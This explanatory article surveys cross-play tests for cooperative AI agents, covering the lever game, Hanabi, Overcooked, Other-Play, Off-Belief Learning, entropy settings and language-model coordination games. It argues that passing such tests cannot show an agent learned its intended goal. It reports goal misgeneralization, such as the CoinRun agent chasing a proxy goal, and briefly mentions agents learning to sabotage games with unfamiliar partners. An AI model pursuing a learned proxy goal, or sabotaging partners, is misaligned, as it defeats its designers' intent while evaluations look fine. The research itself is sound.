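# What passing cross-play tests cannot show about learned proxy objectives

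## What does a cross-play test measure, and what is it meant to catch?

A cross-play test evaluates AI agents that have to cooperate. The tester trains several agents separately, puts them in one team with no practice together, and compares the team's score with the score each agent gets with its own training partners. A large drop suggests that the agent's success depended on those particular partners. The test comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in that field wanted agents that could work with unfamiliar partners, including people, and needed a test that did not require recruiting people every time.

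In the tasks they use, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Usually each agent also observes only part of the situation. Such a task is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent gets its own observation of the current state and picks an action, and the actions together determine the next state and the shared reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed and done so far. The team's policies form a joint policy, and J is the average total reward it earns.

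### Self-play, conventions and the gap

The standard way to train agents for such a task is self-play, in which an agent learns with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. Its self-play score is the score it gets with them. Self-play has produced superhuman programs in two-player games of pure competition, such as chess and poker. These games may have several optimal strategies, but it does not matter which one a training run finds, because all of them do equally well against an optimal opponent. In cooperative tasks, the choice can matter. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Each self-play run settles on one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time, even though robots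 from the same run never do.

Swerving right is a convention, a way of acting that works only because the partner acts on the same understanding, though another way would have worked as well. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) adopts for AI agents. *ConventionPlay* (2026) compares conventions to languages. Two agents can work together if they share one, and an adaptable agent may know several. Cross-play is meant to catch agents that have overfitted to their training partners' conventions, meaning that they rely on conventions other partners do not share.

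Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual definition for two players. Let A and B be joint policies from two separate training runs, with the subscript marking the seat at the table. Then

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ].

The formula averages over both seatings because the two seats may involve different jobs. With S training runs, the tester fills in an S × S table called the cross-play matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the score when run i supplies the first player and run j the second. The diagonal entries are the scores of pairs that learned together, and their mean is the average self-play score. The mean of the other S(S − 1) entries is the average cross-play score. The self-play to cross-play gap is the self-play average minus the cross-play average. Wolski and colleagues write that researchers in the field take a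 small gap to mean that agents coordinate as well with unseen partners as with familiar ones, and a large gap to mean that they rely on arbitrary conventions.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used an early form of the matrix, called joint policy correlation. In one small game, pairs that had learned together scored 30.44 on average, and pairs from separate runs scored 20.03. That is a loss of 34.2 percent, even though every run used identical settings. Two other games showed no such loss, presumably because their players did not need to coordinate. So the size of the gap depends on the task as well as the agents.

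### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with a single move. Two players each pick one of ten levers without knowing the other's choice. If they pick the same lever, they are paid 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pick different levers, they get nothing.

Self-play training settles on a random one of the nine levers that pay 1. Suppose three runs settle on levers 2, 5 and 5. The matrix's diagonal entries are all 1. Off the diagonal, the two entries that pair the second run with the third are also 1 and the other four are 0, so the off-diagonal mean is one third. Any two runs have a 1/9 chance of settling on the same lever, so over many runs average cross-play comes to about 0.11 and the gap to about 0.89.

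Swapping any two of the nine levers leaves the game unchanged, so players who have no common labels for them have no way to settle on one. The 0.9 lever is unique, so two players who have never met can both work out that it is the only lever they can agree on. If both players pull it, they score 0.9, in self-play and cross-play alike. A method that only maximizes the self-play score will never choose it, because two players who match on one of the other nine levers score 1.

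Reaching such agreement at the first encounter is called zero-shot coordination. In the strict research sense, the two sides have agreed only on a learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues have in mind cases like self-driving cars from different firms, which meet on the road every day and cannot agree on each manoeuvre beforehand. The best strategy depends heavily on the assumed partners. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do its best with a population of ordinary self-play agents would spread its choices over the other nine levers, since none of those partners ever pulls the 0.9 lever. An agent that always pulls that lever would score nothing with them.

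### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card, or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and a discard wins a token back. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that does not fit. The best possible score is 25. The game ends when the team loses its third life, and researchers differ on how to score it in that case. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and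 Moradi Pari, 2026) distinguishes strict scoring, which sets the score to zero, from partial scoring, which counts the cards already played.

There are too few hint tokens to describe every card in full, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. A hint about a single card, for example, probably means that the card can be played now. Learning agents also develop such conventions, which can be quite arbitrary. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark a partner's fourth card as safe to discard, and another that used the colour it named to tell its partner which card to play. They tested eleven agents, ten of them from independent runs of the same algorithm, in every two-player pairing, including each agent with itself. Every agent scored 20 or more with itself, but scores fell sharply with other partners, in some cases to almost zero.

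*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game about running a kitchen, to test how agents work with people. Two cooks move around a grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, for a shared reward of 20. Some kitchen layouts are so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way, and in others neither can finish a soup alone. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so neither has hidden information to signal, and the difficulty is in coordinating who does what and when.

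The gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Overcooked varies greatly with the layout. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents in each of five layouts. In Cramped Room, the agents averaged 259 in self-play and 257 in cross-play. In Counter Circuit, where the efficient plan is to pass onions across a counter, they averaged 163 and 59. Gessler and colleagues trace much of that gap to causes other than conventions, so a large gap, usually read as a sign of incompatible conventions, should be interpreted with care.

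### How cross-play became the standard test

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, changes self-play in one respect. In every training episode the algorithm relabels the task at random for each agent, using only relabellings that leave the rules and rewards as they were. In Hanabi these are permutations of the five colours, so that one agent's red may be its partner's blue. Writing φ for a relabelling, the agent maximizes

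J_OP(π) = the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where self-play would maximize J(π₁, π₂). In the lever game, an agent committed to lever 3 now meets a partner whose "lever 3" may be any of the nine, and it can expect 1/9. The 0.9 lever stays where it is under every relabelling and still pays 0.9, so training moves towards it. In Hanabi, a code such as "red means discard" stops paying during training, because the partner receives it in scrambled colours.

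To test this, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds (numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run). The methods were SAD, which was then the strongest learning algorithm for Hanabi; SAD with Other-Play; SAD with an auxiliary task in which the agent also learns to predict whether a card is playable; and SAD with both additions. Each pair of agents played 10,000 two-player games.

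| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods' self-play scores are too similar to tell the methods apart, but their cross-play scores range from near failure to close to the self-play level. In the SAD agents, the cause of the drop was easy to find. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

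Hu and colleagues called cross-play an easy-to-run proxy for coordination with people. They argued that if agents from separate runs of one method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with agents from some other process, and even less likely to work with humans. They came to regard high cross-play as a necessary condition for doing well with people. By that argument, failing the test is evidence that agents will coordinate poorly with people, but passing it does not show that they will coordinate well.

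The Other-Play paper's trial with people shows why the difference matters. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, with partial scoring. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which lost all three lives in 85 percent of its games with them. Yet the self-play agent had passed an easy version of the cross-play test, scoring a respectable 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. The trial was small and the players were not experts.

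These scores are now out of date. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports two-player scores of 24.45 in cross-play and 24.48 in self-play, using a standard algorithm with a larger than usual bonus for keeping choices random during training. With a small bonus, the same algorithm scored 15.45 in cross-play and 24.51 in self-play. Ordinary methods can therefore achieve an almost perfect pass on two-player Hanabi, so what such a pass is worth has become a practical question.

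Cross-play tests have also been applied to language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used nine small games. In one, the first player sees a cat or a dog, and the second player has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or give up 5 to let the second player see the animal. Without a prior agreement about what the light means, showing the animal is the best policy, because it guarantees a net score of 5. Most pairs of different models scored much lower. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2, as the guesser, reasoned that "light on" for the dog was the natural convention. Newer models in the study showed no steady improvement.

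### Proxy objectives

So far the worry has been that an agent pursues the right goal by means that only its training partners understand. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal. The intended objective is what the designers want the agent to pursue. A proxy objective, or proxy goal, matches the intended objective in training but differs from it elsewhere.

The best-known example of a learned proxy objective comes from a single-agent game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level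 as skilfully as before. When they placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably.

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent stays capable in a new situation but uses its capability to pursue a proxy goal it learned in training. An agent that breaks down when conditions change does not count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a flawed target. In goal misgeneralization the reward can be entirely correct, as it was in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts an agent as having a goal if its behaviour looks like competent pursuit of some task, whatever goes on inside the agent. The paper says that which of several equally rewarded goals an agent learns depends on chance and on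 inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training equally well.

One inference from a good cross-play result is that the agents have not overfitted to conventions. This holds if separately trained agents would have settled on different conventions, as the self-play agents in the lever game mostly do. If something leads them all to the same arbitrary convention, the cross-play matrix looks just as good as if they had none. For example, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro did well together in the cat and dog game because both read the light the same way. When the score doesn't drop after a change of partner, the tester learns even less than from a drop, which, as Fukushima and Puphal note, shows that a convention existed but not what it was.

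Doing well with partners it has never met does not show that an agent has learned what its designers wanted. Cross-play varies the partner but usually leaves the rest of the task as it was in training. If a proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended one with every partner in the test, both goals produce the same matrix of cross-play scores.

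## How can agents trained apart share the same arbitrary convention?

The training runs in a typical cross-play test share much, including the learning algorithm, the network design, the code and the labels the code attaches to actions. Any of these can push every run towards the same arbitrary choice, which cross-play cannot expose.

### A hidden order in the lever game

In the lever game, two players score 1 if they choose the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 if they both choose a tenth. Suppose the training program keeps the levers in a list and picks the first one whenever several look equally good. Nobody intended this as a convention, but it makes every run choose the same lever. Any two runs then score 1 together, as each does in self-play, so there is no gap between self-play and cross-play scores. With a partner whose program lists the nine levers in a random order, the average score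 falls to about 0.11.

| How the agent chooses | Self-play | Cross-play, same list | Partner with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the nine best levers in each run | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| First of the nine in the list | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Other-Play | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the usual test, the agent with the arbitrary habit scores 1 and the Other-Play agent scores 0.9. Only testing them with a partner whose labels are shuffled shows which one depends on a private convention.

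If p₁ to p₉ are the shares of training runs that settle on each of the nine levers, the average cross-play score over many runs is

XP = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₉².

Average cross-play is 1/9 with equal shares and 1 if all runs pick the same lever. It reaches 0.9, the Other-Play agent's score, once about 95 percent of runs settle on one lever. The formula depends only on how concentrated the choices are, not on whether there is any reason to prefer that lever.

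Hayler and colleagues found a case of this among language models. They had models read the rules of a game and write a program that plays all the roles. One of the games, a miniature version of Hanabi, has a safe option and two higher-scoring codes that are equally good but incompatible. An algorithm that ignores labels has to take the safe option. The models' programs instead paired A with 1 and C with 2, in alphabetical and numerical order, and scored almost perfectly with one another. In another version, the best code pairs A with 2 and C with 1. The habit of sorting conflicted with that code, and cross-play scores fell.

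Sorting also failed in the cat and dog game. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "light on" meant the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "light off" meant the cat. The order can also change with the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically in German.

Two copies of the same model don't necessarily share a convention either. Hayler and colleagues took models that chose their moves directly and told them their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had previously shown its partner the animal about 75 percent of the time. It now did so only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. It acted as if the two copies shared a code, even though its signals carried almost no information.

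### The label-free coordination problem

Treutlein and colleagues made the shuffling of labels part of the problem itself. In their label-free coordination game, two developers each receive a copy of the same task in which the states, actions, observations and players have been numbered in a random order. The copies are isomorphic, which means that some one-to-one translation between the labels preserves all the rewards and probabilities. Each developer runs a learning algorithm on one copy and obtains a joint policy. To score the result, the organizers translate both policies back to the original labels and pair the first developer's player 1 with the second developer's player 2. For a learning algorithm σ that both developers use, the payoff is

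U(σ) = the average of J(π₁, π′₂),

where π and π′ are the two translated policies and the average runs over all the random numberings and the chance elements of training. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm with the highest U.

An algorithm that takes the first lever in its list scores only 0.11 here, because the developers' lists differ. Other-Play scores 0.9. Its inventors argued informally that it was the best possible algorithm for this setting, but they assumed that only one policy, apart from relabelled versions of it, maximizes the Other-Play score. Treutlein and colleagues used the two-stage lever game to show that this assumption can be false.

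The game has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and before the second round each sees what the other did in the first. The levers are interchangeable, so the players can only choose at random in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If they don't match, they have to choose at random again, because the players are interchangeable too and nothing settles which of them should change levers. If they match, they can either both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either plan earns 1 after a match, so its total value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first, and the total value is −0.5.

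"Repeat" and "switch" both achieve the maximum Other-Play score, so chance determines which one a run learns. Each player's relabelling stays the same for both rounds, so "the lever I pulled before" and "the other lever" keep their meaning under any relabelling. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an algorithm that sometimes learns one plan and sometimes the other still counts as Other-Play but is not optimal for the label-free problem. They suggest that this flaw, rather than poor optimization, may explain why plain Other-Play left a gap of more than 8 points in Hanabi.

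The tie exists only because the game has two levers. With ten levers, "switch" would leave nine to choose from after a match, so "repeat" would be the only plan both players could work out.

### A shared random seed

Treutlein and colleagues then added a tie-break. Each developer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring policy. The scores come from an untrained neural network with random weights. All developers generate those weights from the same random seed, so they have the same network and rank the policies in the same order.

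The ranking must not depend on the levers' original numbers, so the developer's program plays out 2,048 episodes with each policy and renumbers the levers in each episode's record. The first lever to appear becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1. After a match, players who repeat produce a 0 followed by another 0, and players who switch produce a 0 followed by a 1. The network converts each record into a number, and the average over all episodes determines the policy's rank.

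Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-break is optimal for the label-free problem. It is also an equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better with another algorithm while the others use this one. To test it, the researchers trained 320 policies on the two-stage game. Of these, 51 percent adopted one plan and 49 percent the other. The researchers then divided the policies among ten imaginary developers and measured cross-play for different numbers of candidates.

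| Candidates per developer | Average cross-play |
|---|---|
| 1 (no tie-break) | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 8 or more | 0.50 |

A developer needs several candidates because at least one has to follow the preferred plan. With two candidates, there is about a 1 in 4 chance that both follow the other plan. With eight or more, cross-play reaches the theoretical optimum.

Treutlein and colleagues repeated the test with 20 different random networks. Only 4 of the 20 ranked "repeat" above "switch", although they consider "repeat" the more reasonable plan. The other 16 led all the developers to "switch". The cross-play score was the same in both cases.

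### Why the formal problem misses its aim

Treutlein and colleagues took this success as a sign that the problem they had formalized was flawed. Zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude arbitrary agreements, but removing the labels had not excluded them, because the best solution was to agree on an arbitrary random network.

A second game shows that the formal problem can even penalize the sensible policy. It has three rounds, and player 1 has an extra task in the last one, which makes the players distinguishable. After a mismatch in the first round, they can follow a rule such as "player 2 changes levers", which guarantees a match in the second and lets them earn 2 on average. But the choice of player 2 is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both players choose at random again after a mismatch, as in the two-stage game. That policy earns only 1.5 by the same arithmetic,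 so no optimal solution to the label-free problem can learn it. In their experiment, Other-Play produced four incompatible versions of the higher-scoring policy and averaged 0.90 in cross-play. A tie-break among 32 candidates raised the average to 1.97.

They proposed a different setting, where developers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on implementation details such as seeds, parameters or code. They conceded that the distinction is vague and that they had no easy way to formalize it. A fixed random seed is clearly a detail. "Prefer the plan in which the players' actions are more alike" looks like an idea, and it would select "repeat". "Keep the policy that training finds most often" also sounds like an idea. Treutlein and colleagues mention it as a possible tie-break for the three-round game, where one of the four versions turned up in 44 percent of runs.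 But the most frequent policy may well depend on the network and the training settings.

Hanabi provides a less tidy example. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a hierarchy of agents, with random play at the bottom and each higher level learning to play well with the level below. In principle the result depends only on the bottom level, so separate runs should agree. When they trained the levels one after another, the level 5 agents averaged 22.77 points with level 4 agents from their own run and 17.04 with those from other runs. When they trained all levels at the same time, the averages were 23.47 and 23.16. They attribute the improvement to the changing policies at the lower levels, which left the higher levels no fixed partner to overfit to. They describe the change as a simple engineering decision, but agents from separate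 runs coordinated much less well without it.

Ordinary cross-play tests usually vary only the random seed, so they give little information about whether a shared convention comes from implementation details or from the algorithm itself. Wolski and colleagues also varied implementation details that earlier work had found to matter, and concluded that for Other-Play the usual test is a reasonable proxy for their broader one. This gives some reassurance that the usual test's results don't depend on accidents of the code, but it doesn't rule out a bias that comes from the algorithm's central idea, because every faithful implementation has that bias.

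### Rank and colour in Hanabi

Other-Play seems to have such a bias. In Hanabi, its relabellings don't change the ranks, because the game fixes their order. Suppose the red 1 and the red 2 are on the table and a partner has just drawn the red 3. A player can hint "3" or "red", and either hint will lead the partner to play the card if the partner interprets it correctly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report in *Off-Belief Learning* that Other-Play agents consistently learn to hint the rank.

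Other-Play does not rule out colour hints. "The card whose colour I name is playable" is a usable rule however the algorithm permutes the colours. Training seldom arrives at it, perhaps because colour labels, unlike rank labels, change from one episode to the next. Only one of the twelve runs in the original Other-Play study (Hu and colleagues, 2020) ended with a colour-based policy, in which a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card". That agent was the worst partner for the others. Leaving it out raises the average cross-play score of plain Other-Play from 15.32 to 18.28, even though the other agents behave exactly as before.

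To produce colour-hinting agents reliably, the researchers had to add an extra reward for every colour hint during the first half of training, then removed it for the second half. They called the result Color Bot and its rank-hinting counterpart Rank Bot. Cui and colleagues report that Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 with one another and 4.05 with Color Bot. The Other-Play agents' preference for rank is therefore a serious obstacle for a partner who uses colour, but it is barely visible in cross-play among them.

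The network design can have a similar effect. In the 2020 study, agents with the simplest of the four designs worked together almost perfectly. With more complex networks, agents developed different strategies and cross-play scores fell. A tester who had used only the simplest design would have seen little sign of this problem.

### Off-Belief Learning

Some algorithms, most clearly Off-Belief Learning, are designed to make separate training runs agree. In ordinary self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on how the partner uses hints, which depends on how the partner expects others to read them. Many combinations of usage and reading are consistent with each other, and each training run ends up with one of them.

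Off-Belief Learning breaks this circle with a fixed starting policy, π₀, which is usually random play. While learning the new policy, π₁, the agent interprets every past move as if π₀ had made it, and assumes that all players will follow π₁ from then on. Let h be everything the agent has seen and done so far. Q(a | h) is the total reward it can expect from taking action a under these two assumptions. The new policy then chooses each action with probability

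π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | h)/T),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature T sets how much randomness is left. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the best action, and it divides its choices evenly among actions that are equally good.

If π₀ is random, a hint of "green" shows only that certain cards are green, because a random player has no reasons for its hints. The resulting policy is grounded, meaning that it relies only on what the rules reveal. The agent can still give useful hints because it expects its partner to use the facts well. In the cat and dog game, a light switched on by a random player carries no information, so the first player gives up 5 points to show its partner the animal. Agents from ten separate runs earned a net score of 5 with themselves and with each other. Self-play agents used the light, and won 10 points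 with about half of their partners and lost 10 with the rest.

Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ and T determine exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, which π₀ determines, so the policy for that move is fixed. The value of each action at the move before depends on beliefs, also determined by π₀, and on the policy for the last move, which is already fixed. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move. Two developers who use the same π₀ and T will therefore get the same policy, apart from training errors, and their agents will do as well in cross-play as in self-play.

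A unique policy can still contain an arbitrary convention if π₀ contains one. Suppose two developers start from a π₀ that tends to switch the light on for the cat and leave it off for the dog. An agent that interprets the light this way will guess the cat when it is on, so the first player will switch it on for the cat. Both developers end up with this code and score 10 in self-play and cross-play. Using random play as π₀ avoids the problem at the first level. Hu and colleagues proved that any π₀ that ignores private information leads to a grounded policy as T approaches zero.

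In Hanabi, the grounded policy averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and the players knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 percent of the cards they played. Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using each policy as the π₀ for the next. By the fourth level the scores were 24.10 and 23.76, and the agents played more cards based on what their partners' behaviour implied. Agents at the higher levels had developed conventions, which were nearly the same across separate runs.

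These conventions grew out of the order in which first-level agents give hints. They name a card's colour first if that is more likely to leave the partner with a playable card, and otherwise they name its rank first. The order therefore carries some information about the hand, which second-level agents learn to read and later levels build on. Each step has a reason, unlike the choice between two identical levers, but we can't expect a partner who hasn't gone through the same steps to know the resulting convention. Off-Belief Learning makes the growth of conventions orderly enough to study, and Fukushima and Puphal use its levels to locate the conventions in agents' play.

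The guarantee of a single policy also requires players to take turns. When they move at the same time, as in the lever game, Off-Belief Learning is no different from self-play. This can be fixed by putting the moves in sequence and hiding the first until both are complete. The player who moves second then assumes that the first moved at random. Hu and colleagues note that who goes first may change the resulting policy, so developers must also agree on the order.

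Even then, the one policy they get may be poor. In the ten-lever game, a player who expects a random partner values each of the nine best levers at 0.1 and the tenth at 0.09. At a low temperature, it spreads its choices over the nine, and its partner does best by doing the same. Self-play and cross-play scores are both about 0.11. The players have no hidden convention, but they rarely choose the same lever.

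### Learned symmetries

Other-Play prevents only the conventions that its relabellings disturb, so a wider set of relabellings should prevent more. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that a relabelling leave the rules of the game unchanged. It allows any one-to-one relabelling of actions and observations that turns the best self-play policies into other policies that are just as good in self-play. In one of the paper's toy games, two players can coordinate on either of two actions, which lead along different paths to the same total reward. Swapping the actions changes the course of the game, so ordinary Other-Play excludes this swap, but the wider definition includes it because the total reward stays the same.

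An agent can learn these symmetries from experience. It first trains several self-play policies from different seeds. In the Hanabi experiment, it then exchanges a pair of actions and trains a network to transform the observations so that the policies still score well after the exchange. It tries 64 exchanges and keeps the 11 transformations that best preserve the score. The agent then trains with Other-Play, using these transformations in place of the known symmetries.

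| Training method in Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The results in the second row are well below the original Other-Play results, which came from a different base algorithm. Within this comparison, the learned symmetries still removed most of the gap without any prior knowledge that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable.

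The result in OvercookedV2, a revised kitchen game in which some information is hidden, is harder to interpret. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from about 162 to 28, so most of the reduction in the gap between them came from agents doing worse with their own partners.

The wider definition doesn't resolve the choice between "repeat" and "switch" either. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that no symmetry of their kind connects the two plans in the two-lever game, so separate runs can still disagree. They also warn that the method depends heavily on the policies it learns from. For OvercookedV2, they searched for transformations that make two separately trained policies compatible. If all the policies already share a convention, they are compatible from the start, so nothing pushes the search toward an alternative.

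### Biases that people share

Shared biases can be useful, and people often rely on them to coordinate without talking. When asked where they would meet a friend they had lost in New York, for example, people look for a place that stands out to both friends. Treutlein and colleagues allow that a tie-break could rest on a natural bias such as a preference for simplicity, which would favour "repeat". *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) reports a study suggesting that pairs of people carry conventions over from one task to another with similar symmetries. An agent that keeps to what has worked may therefore coordinate well with human partners.

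Some coordination problems cannot be solved without this kind of bias. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that when several options remain symmetric, removing arbitrary conventions does not settle which one the agents should choose. It proposes using shared attention as the extra signal. Network design can also help. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) compared several architectures on tasks whose actions and observations share features, and found that attention-based networks that process the two together were better at using the resemblance to coordinate.

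Language models bring biases of both sorts. Hayler and colleagues tested them on Hint-Guess, a game in which players must connect hints and answers by their meaning. Models that directly chose their moves matched human scores and used the same strategies as people, such as assuming that a partner had a reason for choosing one hint over another, but they occasionally made mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. Models that wrote programs for the same game relied on sorting and list positions, and did poorly.

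A cross-play test among similar agents cannot show whether people share the agents' bias. In the two-stage lever game, agents from each of the 20 random networks scored 0.50 in cross-play. With a person who repeats after a match, agents from 4 of those networks would average 0.5, and those from the other 16 would average −0.5.

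## What besides conventions raises or lowers a cross-play score?

A cross-play score is the reward of a whole team, so anything that affects the team's play affects the score. Changing routine settings of the training algorithm can move it by many points while hardly changing the self-play score. Agents can score poorly with an unfamiliar partner because the partner's habits lead to situations they never met in training, or because they learned in training to sabotage games with unfamiliar partners. Agents that coordinate perfectly can also score poorly if the plan they share is a poor one.

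### The entropy coefficient

The near-perfect cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi came from a larger bonus for random choices during training, which makes agents go on trying alternatives. The measure of this randomness is entropy. For an agent that takes action a with probability p(a), it is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where the sum runs over all available actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The entropy coefficient, α, sets how much the bonus counts relative to the reward.

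Forkel and colleagues compared a low α (0.01) with a high one (0.05, or 0.08 with five players) in Hanabi and kept the other settings the same. They trained the agents with independent PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts each agent's policy in small steps towards higher reward. After training, they made the agents greedy, so each always took its policy's most probable action. Each average comes from four training runs, or five in the five-player game.

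| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A developer who looked only at self-play would have chosen the low coefficient every time.

The size of the two-player effect is uncertain. In a second batch of four runs with the same α of 0.01, cross-play averaged 22.78 instead of 15.45. There is little doubt about the direction, because in the larger games the low-α agents scored almost zero with partners they had not trained with.

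Another setting, λ, can matter as much. PPO agents learn to estimate future rewards, and training relies heavily on these estimates when λ is low but uses only the rewards that actually followed when λ is 1. With α at 0.05, the two-player averages were as follows.

| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

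Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimates can, by chance, favour one of two equivalent signals, and that training then builds a convention on the error. Agents without memory, which could see only the latest observation, also needed a much higher α before separate runs agreed, perhaps because they need very specialized codes to communicate information.

### Why randomness makes separate runs agree

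Forkel and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. One of their examples is a game in which two players choose A, B or C at the same time. They earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses C, they earn 1.

Reward alone pulls a training run towards A or B, depending on where it starts, and players from runs that ended on different letters lose 2 together. Entropy pulls every run towards an even mixture of the three choices. If α is large enough, entropy outweighs reward and all runs end at the same point, which must give A and B equal probability because they are interchangeable. In this game, that happens above a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. C is then the most probable choice, and greedy agents earn 1 with partners from any run.

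The theorem extends this to every Dec-POMDP, the class of cooperative tasks studied in cross-play research. Above some finite threshold for α, training converges to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats all symmetric options alike. Self-play and cross-play scores are therefore equal.

At the end point, the agent's probability of taking action a after history h is proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/α), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. Off-Belief Learning uses a rule of the same form but interprets past moves as if a fixed starting policy had made them. Here Q depends on how the agents themselves play, so at a low α several different policies can each be consistent with their own Q. At a high α, an agent may act almost at random but still give the best action the highest probability, so playing greedily after training, by always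 taking the most probable action, can recover much of the lost score.

The theorem covers only agents that store a separate number for every action in every possible history, which is not feasible in a game as large as Hanabi. It also assumes that training follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to the noisy, finite steps of real training, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer the extension as a conjecture. The evidence that a high α makes runs agree in Hanabi is therefore experimental.

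The effect of the bonus also depends on whether it counts future randomness. PPO rewards randomness only at the current move, and the theorem is about bonuses of this kind. Other algorithms include future randomness in the reward, which gives agents a reason to seek out situations with many options. Suppose that matching on A or B in the game above led to a second round with ten actions that all give zero reward. These other algorithms would favour A and B because they lead to more options, and raising α would strengthen the incentive to settle on either A or B.

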